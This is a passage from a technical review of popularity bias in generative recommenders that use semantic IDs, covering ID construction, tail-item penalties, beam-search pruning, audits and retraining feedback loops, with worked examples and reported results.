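*Not All Branches Are Equal* (Hadad, Roitman and Shapira, 2026) sets a minimum instead of a maximum. It builds a tree by dividing the catalogue into clusters, then dividing each cluster again. Every branch must have at least a share ρ of its parent's interactions, so a parent can have at most 1/ρ branches. If a branch falls short, the method reassigns items to it, choosing the reassignment that adds least to the total distance between items and their cluster centres. A final token numbers the items that still share a branch.

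The minimum gives the model enough examples of each prefix, but a high minimum can leave tail items without a meaningful ID. If ρ were 0.2, the method couldn't separate A from B and C, because B and C together have only 17% of the interactions under first token 1. Only the final number would distinguish the three items. Hadad and colleagues tested much lower values, from 0.001 to 0.05, and found that the best value depended on the dataset.

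Across five Amazon datasets, adding the minimum raised top-ten accuracy by 1% to 4%. Of the 12 tokenizers compared, the full method had the highest average top-ten accuracy for both head and tail items, so improving accuracy for tail items doesn't have to reduce it for head items. These results measure accuracy, not exposure, so they don't show whether tail items also got more places in the recommendations.

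*FSGR* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes both the IDs and the training. It uses optimal transport, which finds the best assignment that meets set quotas, to spread items more evenly over tokens. It then fine-tunes the recommender with a separate frequency correction for each position. Separate corrections make sense because the imbalance can differ greatly between positions, as it does in the six-item catalogue. But correcting tokens doesn't guarantee a fair result for items, as the earlier example of logit adjustment on tokens showed.

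*FSGR* reports in its abstract that Gini fairness improved by over 20% on average across three datasets and three base models, while accuracy remained competitive. If this means the Gini coefficient fell by a fifth, the same change would lower the six-item system's coefficient from 0.69 to 0.55, which is still more concentrated than the log at 0.45. The abstract describes the problem as unfair exposure across item categories, so the coefficient may compare categories rather than single items.

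Wu and colleagues' method, FineSID, doesn't use quotas. During training, each item updates all the codebook vectors instead of only the nearest one, and vectors that few items use move faster. This brings rarely used tokens into use without forcing items onto distant ones. On musical instruments data, the right item appeared in the top ten in 7.0% of tests, compared with 5.8% for LETTER. They report that the gains are particularly large when the data have a long tail.

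### Building tail IDs on head IDs

Ghost, the system that Yin and colleagues designed to protect tail items, assigns IDs in two passes:

1. It takes the most popular 20% of items and gives each a four-token ID by residual quantisation.
2. For each tail item, it finds the head item with the most similar description and copies that item's four tokens.
3. It subtracts the vectors of the copied tokens from the tail item's own vector.
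4. It quantises the remainder into two more tokens.

For example, suppose A and D are the head items and get the one-token IDs (1) and (2). If B and C are most similar to A, and E and F to D, then B and C become (1, 1) and (1, 2), while E and F become (2, 1) and (2, 2). After generating token 1, the model can stop, which recommends A, or continue to B or C. A and B now compete only at this known step, and every interaction with A also teaches the model when to generate token 1, which also starts B's ID.

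Musical instruments, one of the three Amazon datasets that Yin and colleagues used, has 9,922 items, or about four tail items per head item, so once the model has generated a tail item's first four tokens, few other items are still possible. As with the earlier regrouping, though, the new IDs can change exposure only through imperfections in what the model learns or through how the system searches for items.

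Ghost also changes the loss. When the right answer is a tail item, it adds a penalty for giving probability to the tokens of certain head items:

penalty = −Σ log(1 − p(token))

A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the penalty, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.11. Ghost multiplies the total by a weight, which worked best at 0.1, and adds it to the usual cross-entropy loss. It chooses the head items by taking the 200 most similar to the tail item and keeping the five whose IDs share the shortest prefix with the tail item's ID. This rule leaves out the head item whose ID the tail item inherited. When B is the right answer, the penalty can therefore lower D's score but not the score of A, B's closest rival.

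The table compares Ghost on lists of ten items with LC-Rec, the language-model recommender described earlier. Hits are the share of tests in which the list included the right item.

| Dataset | Overall hits: LC-Rec | Ghost | Tail hits: LC-Rec | Ghost | MGU: LC-Rec | Ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 10.46% | 10.17% | 0.40% | 1.73% | 0.338 | 0.096 |
| Arts and crafts | 10.95% | 10.00% | 2.69% | 3.93% | 0.291 | 0.162 |
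| Video games | 9.38% | 8.40% | 2.44% | 3.92% | 0.274 | 0.048 |

Ghost helped tail items on all three datasets but lowered overall accuracy. Instruments was an unusually favourable case, where tail hits more than quadrupled and overall accuracy fell by 3%. On the other two datasets, tail hits rose by about half, while overall accuracy fell by 9% for arts and crafts and 10% for games.

On instruments, LC-Rec gave tail items 560 of the 24,772 top places, and Ghost gave them 9,400. That is 17 times as many places, but only about four times as many hits in lists of ten. Most of the extra places must have gone to users whose next choice was something else. Some of those users may still have liked what they saw, but offline data can't show this.

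### How much the inherited IDs contribute

Yin and colleagues also used the instrument data to train versions of Ghost with some parts removed. The ordinary IDs in this table come from the same kind of clustering as Ghost's, but applied to all items at once.

| IDs | Penalty | Overall hits | Tail hits | MGU | Average popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited (Ghost) | Yes | 10.17% | 1.73% | 0.096 | 210 |
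| Inherited | No | 10.03% | 1.61% | 0.011 | 236 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 11.02% | 0.95% | 0.306 | 358 |
| Ordinary, 4 tokens | No | 11.16% | 0.95% | 0.289 | 268 |
| Ordinary, 6 tokens | No | 11.33% | 0.88% | 0.290 | 270 |
| Ordinary, 4 for head and 6 for tail | No | 10.80% | 0.94% | 0.247 | 289 |

Most of the improvement comes from inheritance. Without the penalty, replacing ordinary four-token IDs with inherited ones raised tail hits from 0.95% to 1.61% and cut MGU from 0.289 to 0.011. This comparison is close to the experiment proposed in the previous section, which trains the same model on two token tables, and it is the best evidence so far that IDs can change how much exposure tail items get. The difference in length between head and tail IDs explains only a little of the result, because length alone reduced MGU to 0.247.

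The ordinary four-token IDs are also a fairer baseline for Ghost than LC-Rec, which uses a different tokenizer. Switching from LC-Rec's tokenizer to ordinary clustered IDs was enough to raise tail hits from 0.40% to 0.95% and overall hits from 10.46% to 11.16%. Ghost raised tail hits by 82% over the ordinary IDs, compared with 330% over LC-Rec, and reduced overall hits by 9%, compared with 3%.

The penalty's effect depends on the IDs. With inherited IDs, it reduced the average popularity of recommended items from 236 to 210 interactions and slightly improved accuracy, but MGU rose from 0.011 to 0.096. With ordinary IDs, it left tail hits unchanged and made the recommended items a third more popular on average. The IDs are therefore the better starting point for an engineer who wants to try only one part of Ghost.

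### Does Ghost overshoot?

The penalty shifted recommendations toward less popular items, yet it worsened MGU. One possible explanation is that tail items' share of recommendations already roughly matched their share of the log, and the penalty pushed it higher. MGU doesn't distinguish too much exposure from too little, so this would count as more bias.

We can check this by estimating the tail's share of the log. An earlier section used LC-Rec's MGU to show that head items had at most 65% of the interactions. A smaller version of LC-Rec had an MGU of 0.357 in lists of five, which lowers that limit to 64.3%, so tail items had at least 35.7%. Ghost gave tail items 37.9% of the top places, which is at most 2.2 percentage points above their share of the log and may be equal to it or below it.

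When lists grew from five items to ten, Ghost's MGU rose from 0.060 to 0.096 while average popularity fell from 249 to 210. The most likely reason is that tail items took a growing share of places, exceeding their share of the log. If so, they had at least 45% of the places in lists of ten, and head items were about ten percentage points below their share of the log. This would be over-correction if exposure should match past interactions, but not if every item should get equal exposure, since the tail contains 80% of the items. Reporting group unfairness with its sign would show whether tail items were over-represented relative to the log.

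Two systems can divide places between head and tail items equally well, as measured by MGU, and still differ greatly in how well they match items to users. Yin and colleagues tested a simpler method, training a recommender on histories in which they had replaced head items with similar tail items 37.5% of the time. They chose this rate to balance a log in which head items have 80% of interactions, although head items' share in this data was no more than 64%. MGU was 0.011, the same as for inherited IDs without the penalty. But tail hits were only 0.84%, about half as many as with those IDs, and overall hits fell to 9.14%.

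### Shortening the history instead

*Rethinking Item Tokenization in Generative Recommenders* changes how the model reads the user's history but not the IDs it generates. When two tokens, such as 7 and 4, often appear next to each other within item IDs, the method replaces the pair wherever it occurs in a history with a single new token, called a semantic subword. The model then uses less of its attention to reassemble each past item from its tokens. A second step finds pairs of two-token prefixes that often occur close together in users' histories and adds training examples of users moving from one prefix to the other.

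On Yelp, the study measured exposure in the top position. Here the tail is the least popular half of the items, and the middle group is the next 30%.

| Method | Top 20% of items | Middle 30% | Bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IDs | 95.1% | 4.1% | 0.85% |
| Subwords | 95.6% | 3.4% | 1.00% |
| Subwords and extra examples | 92.2% | 6.1% | 1.67% |

Subwords alone slightly increased the tail's share, but the places came from the middle group rather than the head. Most of the improvement came from the extra examples, perhaps because a common prefix covers obscure items as well as popular ones. With both steps, NDCG for tail items rose from 0.0045 to 0.0074 and stayed about the same for head items, so this method helped the tail without the accuracy loss seen with Ghost. Even then, half of the catalogue had less than 2% of the top places.

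The study also tried using subwords in the IDs that the model generates. The share of tests with a hit in the top ten fell from 4.1% to 3.3%, and for items whose IDs contained a subword it was only 0.02%. The new tokens were rarely the right answer in training, so the search dropped them early in favor of more common tokens. Giving tail items special tokens or IDs of a different length could cause the same problem. Ghost may avoid it because its tail IDs begin with four tokens that the model also generates for head items, so the rare choices come later, when there are fewer alternatives.

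### What it costs to change the IDs

Every one of these repairs requires some training, but they differ in how much of the existing system they disturb.

| Repair | Which generated IDs change | ID length | Needs a head-tail split |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAB | Those that contain a split token | Same | No |
| Cap on impressions | Potentially all | Same | No |
| Minimum share per branch | Potentially all | 4 or 5 tokens worked best | No |
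| Ghost | Potentially all | 2 extra tokens for tail items | Yes |
| Semantic subwords | None | Shorter in histories only | No |

Changing item IDs is disruptive in a live system because stored histories, lookup tables and sometimes ranking models all use them. A model trained on the old IDs will misread histories written in the new ones, so engineers have to switch everything at once or run two versions side by side. They can limit the disruption by choosing which items keep their old tokens. When CRAB splits first token 1 in the six-item catalogue, either A keeps that token or B and C do. If A keeps it, the IDs of B and C change, but those two items account for only 10% of interactions, whereas A alone accounts for 50%.

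Ghost gives tail items IDs of six tokens instead of four, so generating a tail item takes two more steps. Tail items have at least 35.7% of the interactions in the instrument data, which brings the average to about 4.7 tokens per interaction. Histories become about 18% longer, and the attention mechanism compares about 39% more token pairs. Subwords shortened the average history on Yelp from 32.5 tokens to 29.3, but the extra examples used up the training time this saved.

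The extra length may be justified for tail items. *Learning Variable-Length Tokenization for Generative Recommendation* (2026) compared IDs of 4 to 10 tokens on four datasets and found that tail items benefited from longer IDs, while head items did well with short ones. Its explanation is that frequent interactions are enough to tell head items apart, while tail items depend more on details of their descriptions. Other systems differ on which items get longer IDs. According to the subword study, VSID gives them to rare items and SARQ gives them to popular ones.

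Ghost's IDs depend on which items are in the top 20%, and that changes as new items become popular and old ones fade. Suppose item D is just inside the top 20%, item E is just outside it, and E overtakes D. E now needs a head ID of its own, and D needs to inherit one from another item. F, a tail item that had inherited D's ID, may need a new one too. The instrument data has an average of four tail items per head item, so one item leaving the head can change about five IDs. Engineers could reduce these changes by updating the split on a fixed schedule, or by moving an item only when it is well past the boundary, but some items would have out-of-date IDs in the meantime.

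New items are easier to add. In the tree that Hadad and colleagues build, a new item follows the nearest branch at each level, so no existing ID has to change. Ghost can treat a new item as part of the tail and give it the first four tokens of a similar head item. Peng and colleagues found that the few new items a trained TIGER model recommended mostly had familiar tokens and prefixes. Inheriting tokens from a head item guarantees that the first four are familiar, but not the last two.

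## How token-by-token generation loses tail items, and how to keep them

Training and semantic IDs together determine the probability the model assigns to each item for a user. To find the most probable items, the system then builds IDs one token at a time and discards most partial IDs along the way. This search can drop an item even if the model assigns it a higher probability than any other.

### How pruning misses the likeliest item

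Suppose that, for one user of the six-item catalogue, the model gives the items these probabilities:

| First token | Items | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0.25, B 0.20, C 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 2 | D 0.03, E 0.02, F 0.40 | 0.45 |

A beam of one keeps first token 1, which has the higher total probability, and then returns A. The most likely item is F, a tail item, but the search drops it at the first step. A beam of two keeps both first tokens and correctly returns F and A.

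The outcome depends on how the IDs group the items. If A has its own first token, B shares one with C, and D shares one with E and F, the first tokens have total probabilities of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, and a beam of one returns F. Pruning can also hurt a head item. With the original IDs, if A had a probability of 0.35, E 0.32, F 0.28 and D 0.05, a beam of one would return E instead of A. Pruning therefore disadvantages items whose prefixes have a low total probability, whether or not the items are popular. It harms the tail in particular when popular items make up most of the high-probability prefixes.

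An ordinary beam search doesn't show when it has made such a mistake. *Speculative Decoding for Semantic-ID-Based Generative Recommendations* (Chaudhari, 2026) shows how to check for one. A prefix's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its items, so no item can be more probable than its prefix. When the search returned A, with probability 0.25, it had dropped a prefix with probability 0.45. That prefix could have held an item up to 1.8 times as probable as A (0.45/0.25), and F is in fact 1.6 times as probable. If every dropped prefix had been below 0.25, A would certainly have been the best item.

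Chaudhari's SIDECAR starts with a draft list of candidates, which a system that uses less compute can prepare in advance. It scores the whole draft in one model call, then expands only the prefixes that could still lead to a better item. When the model concentrated its probability on a few items, SIDECAR returned the same lists as beam search with less than half as many calls. As the probabilities became more even, beam search increasingly missed the most probable items because their prefixes had low total probability. SIDECAR finds the items with the highest probability under the model, so it can't correct a popularity bias already in those probabilities.

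### Small advantages at several tokens

Yin and colleagues, who built Ghost, argue that token-by-token generation also multiplies bias. Suppose that wherever a head item's token competes with a tail item's token, the model exaggerates the odds in favour of the head token by a factor γ. If the tail item faces z such contests, the exaggeration grows to:

γ × γ × … × γ = γᶻ

With γ at 1.3, three contests give 1.3³, or about 2.2.

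The argument assumes that γ is above 1 in every contest, and the case for this has the problems described in the section on softmax. If the model favoured the tail token at some positions, the errors would partly cancel. The figure of 2.2 is also a change in odds, and the tail item's probability usually falls by less. If two tokens are equally likely and the model exaggerates the odds by a factor of 1.3, the tail token's probability drops from 0.50 to 0.43, a factor of 1.15. Three such steps reduce the item's probability by a factor of 1.5. The reduction approaches 2.2 only if the tail token is unlikely at every step.

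Lin and colleagues treat generation as cascaded ranking, in which each token narrows the set of candidates, and they measured popularity bias at each token. They sorted tokens into eight groups by popularity, then compared how often TIGER generated each group with how often the group occurred in test data on video games. For the most popular group, they report amplification of 160%, 200%, 300% and 325% at the four token positions.

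The study's headline figure of 246% is the average of these four numbers. It describes one group of tokens in one dataset and does not mean that popular items received 246% more exposure. The wording is also unclear about whether an amplification of 200% means twice or three times as often.

If the measurement worked as Lin and colleagues explain, the multiplication that Yin and colleagues describe can't have caused the rise from the first position to the last, though the pattern looks similar. Lin and colleagues gave the model the correct earlier tokens at each position and recorded the token it generated next, so a mistake at the first token could not affect the second. Recording only the generated token also adds some amplification, since an option with a 40% chance can be chosen every time. The figures are better evidence that later tokens are harder to predict. The right token was among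 the model's top five in 12.3% of cases at the first position and 10.0% at the second.

Lin and colleagues attribute the problem to the model using the same view of the user's history and the same amount of computation for every token. Their method, CARE, changes both. To generate the first token, the model uses only the first token of each past item, which gives a broad picture of the user's interests. Each later step adds one more token from each past item. CARE also inserts a few learned vectors before each new token, which let the model process the history further without extra passes, and a loss term keeps these vectors different from each other.

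On the video game data, CARE raised TIGER's accuracy in lists of ten from 5.0% to 5.4%. It also cut the share of places in lists of five that went to the five most recommended items from 22.8% to 15.2%. Together, these changes suggest that TIGER had been making poor use of the histories and relying too much on popular tokens. Adding vectors before the last two tokens helped more than before the first two. Averaged over TIGER and LETTER, training took 4.9% longer with CARE and generation 1.5% longer.

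### Wrong prefixes and near-certain tokens

A model trains only on correct prefixes but in use must continue from its own tokens (see the first section). Suppose a user wants F, with the ID (2, 3), but the model generates 1 as the first token. In the log, A's second token follows 1 five times out of six, so the model could then generate that token and recommend A. An early mistake can therefore turn into a recommendation for a popular item.

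*GENPLUGIN* (2025) addresses this by replacing some of the correct tokens during training with tokens that one of its encoders predicts, so the model learns to continue after a wrong token. For tail items, it also retrieves data on relevant users to help the model generate the right tokens. The paper reports substantially better tail recommendations when the method is added to several generative recommenders. However, this training can't recover F once the first token is 1. Even if the model correctly generates 3 as the second token, the resulting ID is (1, 3), which belongs to C. To recommend F, the system must either keep first token 2 in the beam or accept an ID that is partly wrong.

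Correcting for length also distorts rankings in recommenders that generate titles. A long title has more token probabilities to multiply, which tends to lower its score, so engineers often divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. *Decoding Matters* (2024) found that this gives an unfair advantage to titles with near-certain tokens, such as the last words of a name that can end in only one way. Suppose one title has two tokens, each with a log-probability of −2, and another has the same two plus two almost certain ones. Both total about −4, but dividing by length gives −2 for the first and about −1 for the second, so the second ranks higher.

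*Decoding Matters* recommends not dividing by length, because titles have nearly equal lengths once the near-certain tokens are removed. *LBR* (2026) reports that substantial length bias remains even then.

Semantic IDs that all have the same length avoid the problem, but it can return if tail items get longer IDs, as they do in Ghost. Chaudhari points out that most prefixes beyond the first position lead to a single item. If the system allows only real IDs, every remaining token of that item has a probability of 1. Dividing the score by ID length would then raise a tail item's score for its extra tokens, even if the user was no more likely to want it. This boost would depend on the shape of the token table rather than on the user, though it might look like a correction for popularity bias.

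### Where the beam loses tail items

*ReSID* (Zou, Xing and colleagues, 2026; another paper uses the same name for a different method) tracked where the right answers dropped out of a beam search. The test used Amazon data on 3,686 industrial products. Tail items had been the right answer one to six times in training, and head items at least 12 times. Each ID had six tokens with 16 options per position, and the beam held 20 partial IDs.

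After two tokens, the search had dropped the prefixes of 62.5% of tail targets. By the end, it had lost 90.2% of tail targets, compared with 58.7% of head targets.

The search does not cause all of these losses. A beam of 20 produces only 20 IDs, so even a perfect search would lose any target outside the model's own top 20. *Understanding Semantic IDs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins to separate search losses from the model's own low rankings. It looks at targets that a different model, which scores whole items, had ranked in its top ten. Only 29.9% of these targets were still available after TIGER's last semantic token. This is better evidence that generation loses plausible items, although it also counts cases where TIGER itself gave the item a low probability.

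Wang, Li and colleagues propose using the other model's ranking during the search. Before each pruning step, their method gives extra weight to prefixes of highly ranked items. With the same IDs and beam width, this raised the share of all targets still available before the final ranking from 5.1% to 8.5%. The generative recommender needs no retraining, but the system must run a second ranking method for every user. If that method is SASRec, its own popularity bias will influence which prefixes the search keeps.

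### Accepting partly correct IDs

ReSID changes how the IDs are built, how the search chooses prefixes and how the system matches generated IDs to items. Residual quantisation builds IDs sequentially, with each token encoding what the earlier ones did not capture. ReSID instead splits an item's vector into equal-sized parts and encodes each part independently as its own token. For item B's vector, (3.4, 0.6), one token would encode 3.4 and the other 0.6. Zou and colleagues call these parallel IDs, but the model still generates their tokens one after another.

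Zou and colleagues argue that sequential IDs accumulate popularity bias, because a token chosen to suit head items distorts the residual that the next token must encode. Their proof assumes that every distortion points towards the head items. With three tokens per ID and 256 options per token, switching from sequential to parallel IDs raised tail recall from 8.6% to 13.0%. Tail recall is the share of tests with a tail target in which that target appeared in a list of up to 200 items.

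Part of the improvement comes from the model rather than the search. The average cross-entropy loss for tail targets was 11.9 with sequential six-token IDs and 10.7 with parallel ones, so the model with parallel IDs typically gave a tail target about 3.4 times as much probability before the search pruned anything.

Because the tokens are independent, an ID with some wrong tokens is still useful. ReSID accepts any item whose ID differs from a generated one in at most three of the six positions. If the model generates (4, 7, 2, 9, 1, 5), for example, an item with the ID (4, 7, 2, 9, 6, 5) counts as a match with one error. Items with fewer errors rank higher, and the score of the generated ID breaks ties.

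On the industrial data, 9.75% of tail targets exactly matched a generated ID, and 41.6% matched with up to three errors. If all tokens were equally common and unrelated to the user's choice, only about 8% would match this closely. Many of these near matches still ranked too low for the list, but partial matching raised tail recall from 9.75% to 20.39%.

That comparison favors partial matching because its lists were longer. With exact matching, a beam of 20 can fill only about 20 places, or a few more if several items share an ID, while partial matching can fill all 200. The effect of list length is visible in the table, which gives recall on a second dataset, Amazon office products, where Zou and colleagues removed one part of ReSID at a time.

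| Version of ReSID | All targets, top 50 | All targets, top 200 | Tail, top 50 | Tail, top 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 21.8% | 31.5% | 8.1% | 20.5% |
| Exact matching only | 20.8% | 21.1% | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| No popularity correction | 21.2% | 31.3% | 6.5% | 18.8% |
| No matching to user's tastes | 20.2% | 30.1% | 7.5% | 19.3% |
| Sequential IDs | 22.1% | 29.5% | 7.7% | 17.0% |

Partial matching nearly triples tail recall in lists of 200 but adds only 1.3 percentage points in lists of 50, where the popularity correction contributes slightly more.

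### Correcting the search for popularity

Partial matching can't help if the beam has dropped every ID close to the target. On the industrial data, this had happened to 50.4% of tail targets by the fourth token and 58.4% by the last. ReSID therefore adjusts the scores that decide which prefixes survive:

adjusted logit = logit − 0.5 × log(token's training frequency after this prefix)

This is logit adjustment applied during the search instead of during training. Suppose a model without histories has generated 1 as the first token in the six-item catalogue. The adjustment lowers A's probability from 83% to 61% and raises B's from 10% to 21%.

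Correcting for popularity alone could fill the beam with obscure items that the user doesn't want. ReSID also compares a vector for the user with the text vectors of all the items under each prefix, and favours tokens that improve the match. When Zou and colleagues replaced the user's vector with another user's, tail recall fell from 21.2% to 20.6% for industrial products and from 20.5% to 18.4% for office products. The comparison therefore uses information specific to the user, although the effect is small for industrial products.

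The adjusted search recovers few items that an ordinary beam search misses by a wide margin. ReSID found 357 tail targets on the industrial data, and only 10 of them would have been more than three errors away from every ID in an ordinary beam. Zou and colleagues also compared tail prefixes that the beam had dropped with irrelevant prefixes that it had kept. The kept prefix was more common in training in 84% to 95% of these pairs, but correcting a single step reversed the order in only 1% to 4%. Popularity is closely associated with which prefixes the beam keeps, but a moderate correction rarely changes the outcome. The correction probably helps more by moving near matches up the list.

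On the industrial data, ReSID had a tail recall of 21.2% in lists of 200, against 16.1% for Ghost and 4.6% for TIGER. Its overall recall was 33.8%, below OneRec's 36.7%, the best result. In lists of ten, ReSID led Ghost on tail recall by only one percentage point (3.5% against 2.5%). On Alibaba's own data, with 4.2 million items, ReSID led on both tail and overall recall. All these results come from a single random seed, so small differences may be due to chance.

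ReSID is also faster because partial matching lets it use a narrower beam. The other systems used beams of 200 on the public datasets, and took 2 to 8 times as long per request across all datasets.

Alibaba tested ReSID for 12 days in July 2026 on an advertising platform, where it replaced a generator similar to TIGER. Tail items' share of exposure rose by 4.0%, and advertising revenue rose by 1.3%. The 4.0% is probably a relative change, in which case a tail share of 20% would become 20.8%. The effect is much smaller than the offline results might suggest, but ReSID was only one source of candidates, and the later ranking models stayed the same. The test is still evidence that a platform can give tail items more exposure without losing revenue.

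### Scoring whole items instead

A recommender can avoid pruning by scoring every item directly. *SimGR* (Zhao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a language model that turns the user's history into a single vector. Each item's vector is the average of its token embeddings, and its score is the inner product of the two vectors. The method, called DiGR in a later version of the paper, works much like SASRec, except that items with tokens in common share what the model learns about those tokens.

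Zhao and colleagues also measured how much beam width matters for LC-Rec on musical instruments. They used the top five items from a beam of 100 as a reference and counted how many of those items narrower beams found.

| Beam width | Top-five overlap with reference | NDCG, lists of ten | Time for all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.7% | 0.0754 | 2.4 hours |
| 20 | 78.2% | 0.0784 | 3.0 hours |
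| 50 | 90.3% | 0.0795 | 4.4 hours |
| 100 | 100% | 0.0808 | 7.1 hours |

Widening LC-Rec's beam from 20 to 100 changed more than a fifth of its top five recommendations but improved NDCG by only 3%, so most of the changes must have replaced one wrong item with another. SimGR reached an NDCG of 0.0868 using the same language model. The wider beam closed less than a third of the gap to SimGR, so most of SimGR's advantage probably comes from how it learns to score items rather than from avoiding pruning.

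Direct scoring is practical with the 10,000 to 21,000 items in these datasets. With billions of items, a platform would normally use an approximate search for the nearest item vectors, which can also miss items. Popularity can still affect the scores under direct scoring, because SimGR trains with softmax cross-entropy over whole items, which can give popular items an advantage through the length and direction of their vectors.

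Some systems save time by predicting all the tokens of an ID at once and multiplying their probabilities. Zhao and colleagues prove that this distorts item probabilities when the tokens depend on each other. In the six-item log, first token 1 has a share of 0.60 and second token 1 a share of 0.70, so A would get 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 instead of its true 0.50. D would get 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28 instead of 0.20 because it shares its second token with A. F would drop from 0.10 to 0.056. The method never drops a prefix, but a tail item can still lose probability to an item with more popular tokens.

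### Searching where it is likely to help

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Search Where It Pays*, keep token-by-token generation but choose more carefully which prefixes to explore. Their system at Tencent, V-STAR, trains an additional small model to predict how good the items under a prefix will be for the user. In training, a correct prefix earns a reward, and a wrong one incurs a smaller penalty if its items resemble the one the user chose. The search starts with a narrow beam and then returns to prefixes with a high priority:

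priority = predicted value + 0.1 × entropy of the next token

Entropy is high when several next tokens are about equally likely, and further search is most likely to change the result in these cases. For the user at the start of this section, a good value model could lead the search back to first token 2, even though first token 1 has a higher total probability.

In one example from the office data, a customer bought postcards, mailers and stickers, then a digital scale. The scale's first token did not appear in the customer's earlier history. V-STAR's search found the scale, but beam search missed it and filled six of its ten places with items that shared a first token with a past purchase.

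With the same trained recommender, value-guided search modestly raised the overall share of tests with the right item in the top ten, from 16.1% to 16.4% for industrial products and from 16.8% to 17.5% for office products. On the office data, it often matched a beam search that used three or four times as much computation.

V-STAR still uses ordinary beam search by default when serving users, to keep response times short. The guided search runs during training, where it finds better candidates for the recommender to learn from. In a five-day test on WeChat Channels, V-STAR increased the value of sales from advertising by 1.2%, but this reflects better training rather than a better search during serving. Jiang and colleagues report accuracy, reward and diversity, none of which measures how much exposure moved from head items to tail items.

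### Comparing the beam with the whole catalogue

Before paying for a different search, an auditor can check how much the current one contributes to the bias:

1. Take a random sample of users and keep the model, the token table and the histories fixed.
2. Calculate the probability of every item for each user by multiplying its token probabilities.
3. Make an exact list from the most probable items, using the same length and the same rules for shared IDs and past purchases as the live system.
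4. Compare the exact lists with the beam's lists, both item by item and by the share of places that head items receive.

Items with the same prefix share most of the calculation, which reduces the work. In the six-item catalogue, the model scores all six items in three runs, one for the first token and one after each of its two values. A prefix with only one possible continuation needs no run.

In the example from the softmax section, items A and D received 70% of choices, 85% of the model's probability and 90% of places. Turning probabilities into lists added the last five percentage points. If exact lists gave A and D 89% of places, four of those points would come from showing only the most probable items and one from the beam, so widening the beam could achieve very little. If exact lists gave them 86%, four points would come from the beam, and a better search would be worth the extra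 computation.

It also helps to look up the exact rank of each tail item that the beam left out but the user later chose. If the item ranks high enough for the exact list, the search dropped it, and a wider beam or one of the guided searches may recover it. If it ranks far lower, such as 500th, the training or the IDs are the cause.

With millions of items, exact scoring may be too slow even for a sample. The auditor can instead use a much wider beam as the reference and record the probability of each prefix the beam drops. By Chaudhari's rule, the reference list is exact for any user whose dropped prefixes are all less probable than the last item on the list. For other users, the recorded probabilities limit how much more probable a missing item could be than that last item.

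## Retraining on the system's own recommendations, and using larger models

The audits described so far examine one trained model at one moment. A live platform retrains its recommender on users' new choices, many of which were made in response to the recommender's earlier lists. A small popularity bias could therefore grow with every retraining. Platforms also tend to replace their models with larger ones, and researchers disagree about whether that reduces or increases popularity bias.

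### How the loop works

The system shows items, users choose among them, and engineers add the choices to the log and retrain. Suppose the six-item system again gives A 70 of 100 places and gives B and C none, and every user chooses the item shown. The log grows from 100 interactions to 200, and A's share rises from 50% to 60%. B and C gain no interactions, so their shares halve to 3% and 2%.

If the retrained system again gives A 1.4 times its share of the log, A gets 84% of the places in the second round and 95% in the third. After the third round, A makes up 75% of the log. A system without amplification would give A half the places each round, and A's share of the log would stay at 50%. Retraining therefore makes the log more unequal, on average, only if the system amplifies the existing imbalance.

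Choices that users make outside the recommendations slow this loop. If half of the new choices came from search and followed the original shares, A's share of the log would rise to 55% instead of 60%. Users' preferences can also work against the loop. Users chose B three times as often as A per showing, so B would gain quickly if the system showed it, but the system gives B no places.

### The RecLoop simulation

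Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated this loop with RecLoop, described in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* They used Amazon reviews of office products (4,905 users and 2,420 items) and of toys and games (19,412 users and 11,924 items). The language model Qwen3-8B played each user, using a profile based on a real customer's purchases and reviews. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender showed every simulated user five products, the user had to pick one, and the recommender was then retrained on the users' histories, which now included their latest picks. The simulated users remembered their last five choices and revised their profiles every five cycles.

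Two of the four recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, score whole items. Mamba4Rec replaces SASRec's attention with another way of summarising a sequence. The other two, TIGER and OneRec, generate semantic IDs. By the final cycle, simulated choices made up at least 56% of the training data for office products and 62% for toys, so the results depend heavily on how the simulated users behaved.

Yang, Sun and colleagues measured how similar two users' lists were by dividing the number of items the lists share by the number of different items in the two lists combined. Two lists of five with one item in common score 1/9, or 0.11. The table shows this score averaged over all pairs of users in the final cycle, and the Gini coefficient of exposure for toys in the first and final cycles.

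| System | Overlap, office | Overlap, toys | Gini, toys, first | Gini, toys, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 | 0.760 |
| TIGER | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| OneRec | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 | 0.916 |

For office products, the generative systems kept users' lists more distinct from one another. Two typical SASRec users shared nearly two of their five items, while two OneRec users shared less than one. For toys, TIGER also kept lists more distinct, but OneRec ended with the most overlap of the four systems.

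Exposure became more concentrated under every system. On office products, the final Gini coefficients ranged from 0.966 for OneRec to 0.993 for SASRec. On toys, TIGER ended with both the most concentrated exposure and the least overlap between users. Both can happen because a small share of the catalogue can still contain many items. A Gini coefficient of 0.970 would result if 3% of the toys, about 360, shared all the places equally, and two users who each get five toys from a pool of 360 will rarely get the same one. Lists can therefore look personal while most of the catalogue goes unseen, and an auditor who measures only overlap would miss the concentration.

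Retraining reduced the variety of toys shown more for SASRec than for TIGER, but TIGER's exposure was already far more concentrated before any simulated choice entered the log. Over the 15 cycles, the equivalent pool of equally shown toys shrank from 40% of the catalogue to 9% for SASRec, and from 7% to 3% for TIGER.

The range of product categories in each user's list also narrowed in most cases, fastest at the start for SASRec and Mamba4Rec. OneRec was an exception for toys at the most detailed category level. Its lists there stayed more varied than at the start, although it showed fewer different toys overall than the other systems.

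### Where TIGER narrowed

Semantic IDs make it possible to see where variety disappears during generation. On office products, the ten most common first tokens made up 27.0% of TIGER's output in the first cycle and 86.6% in the last.

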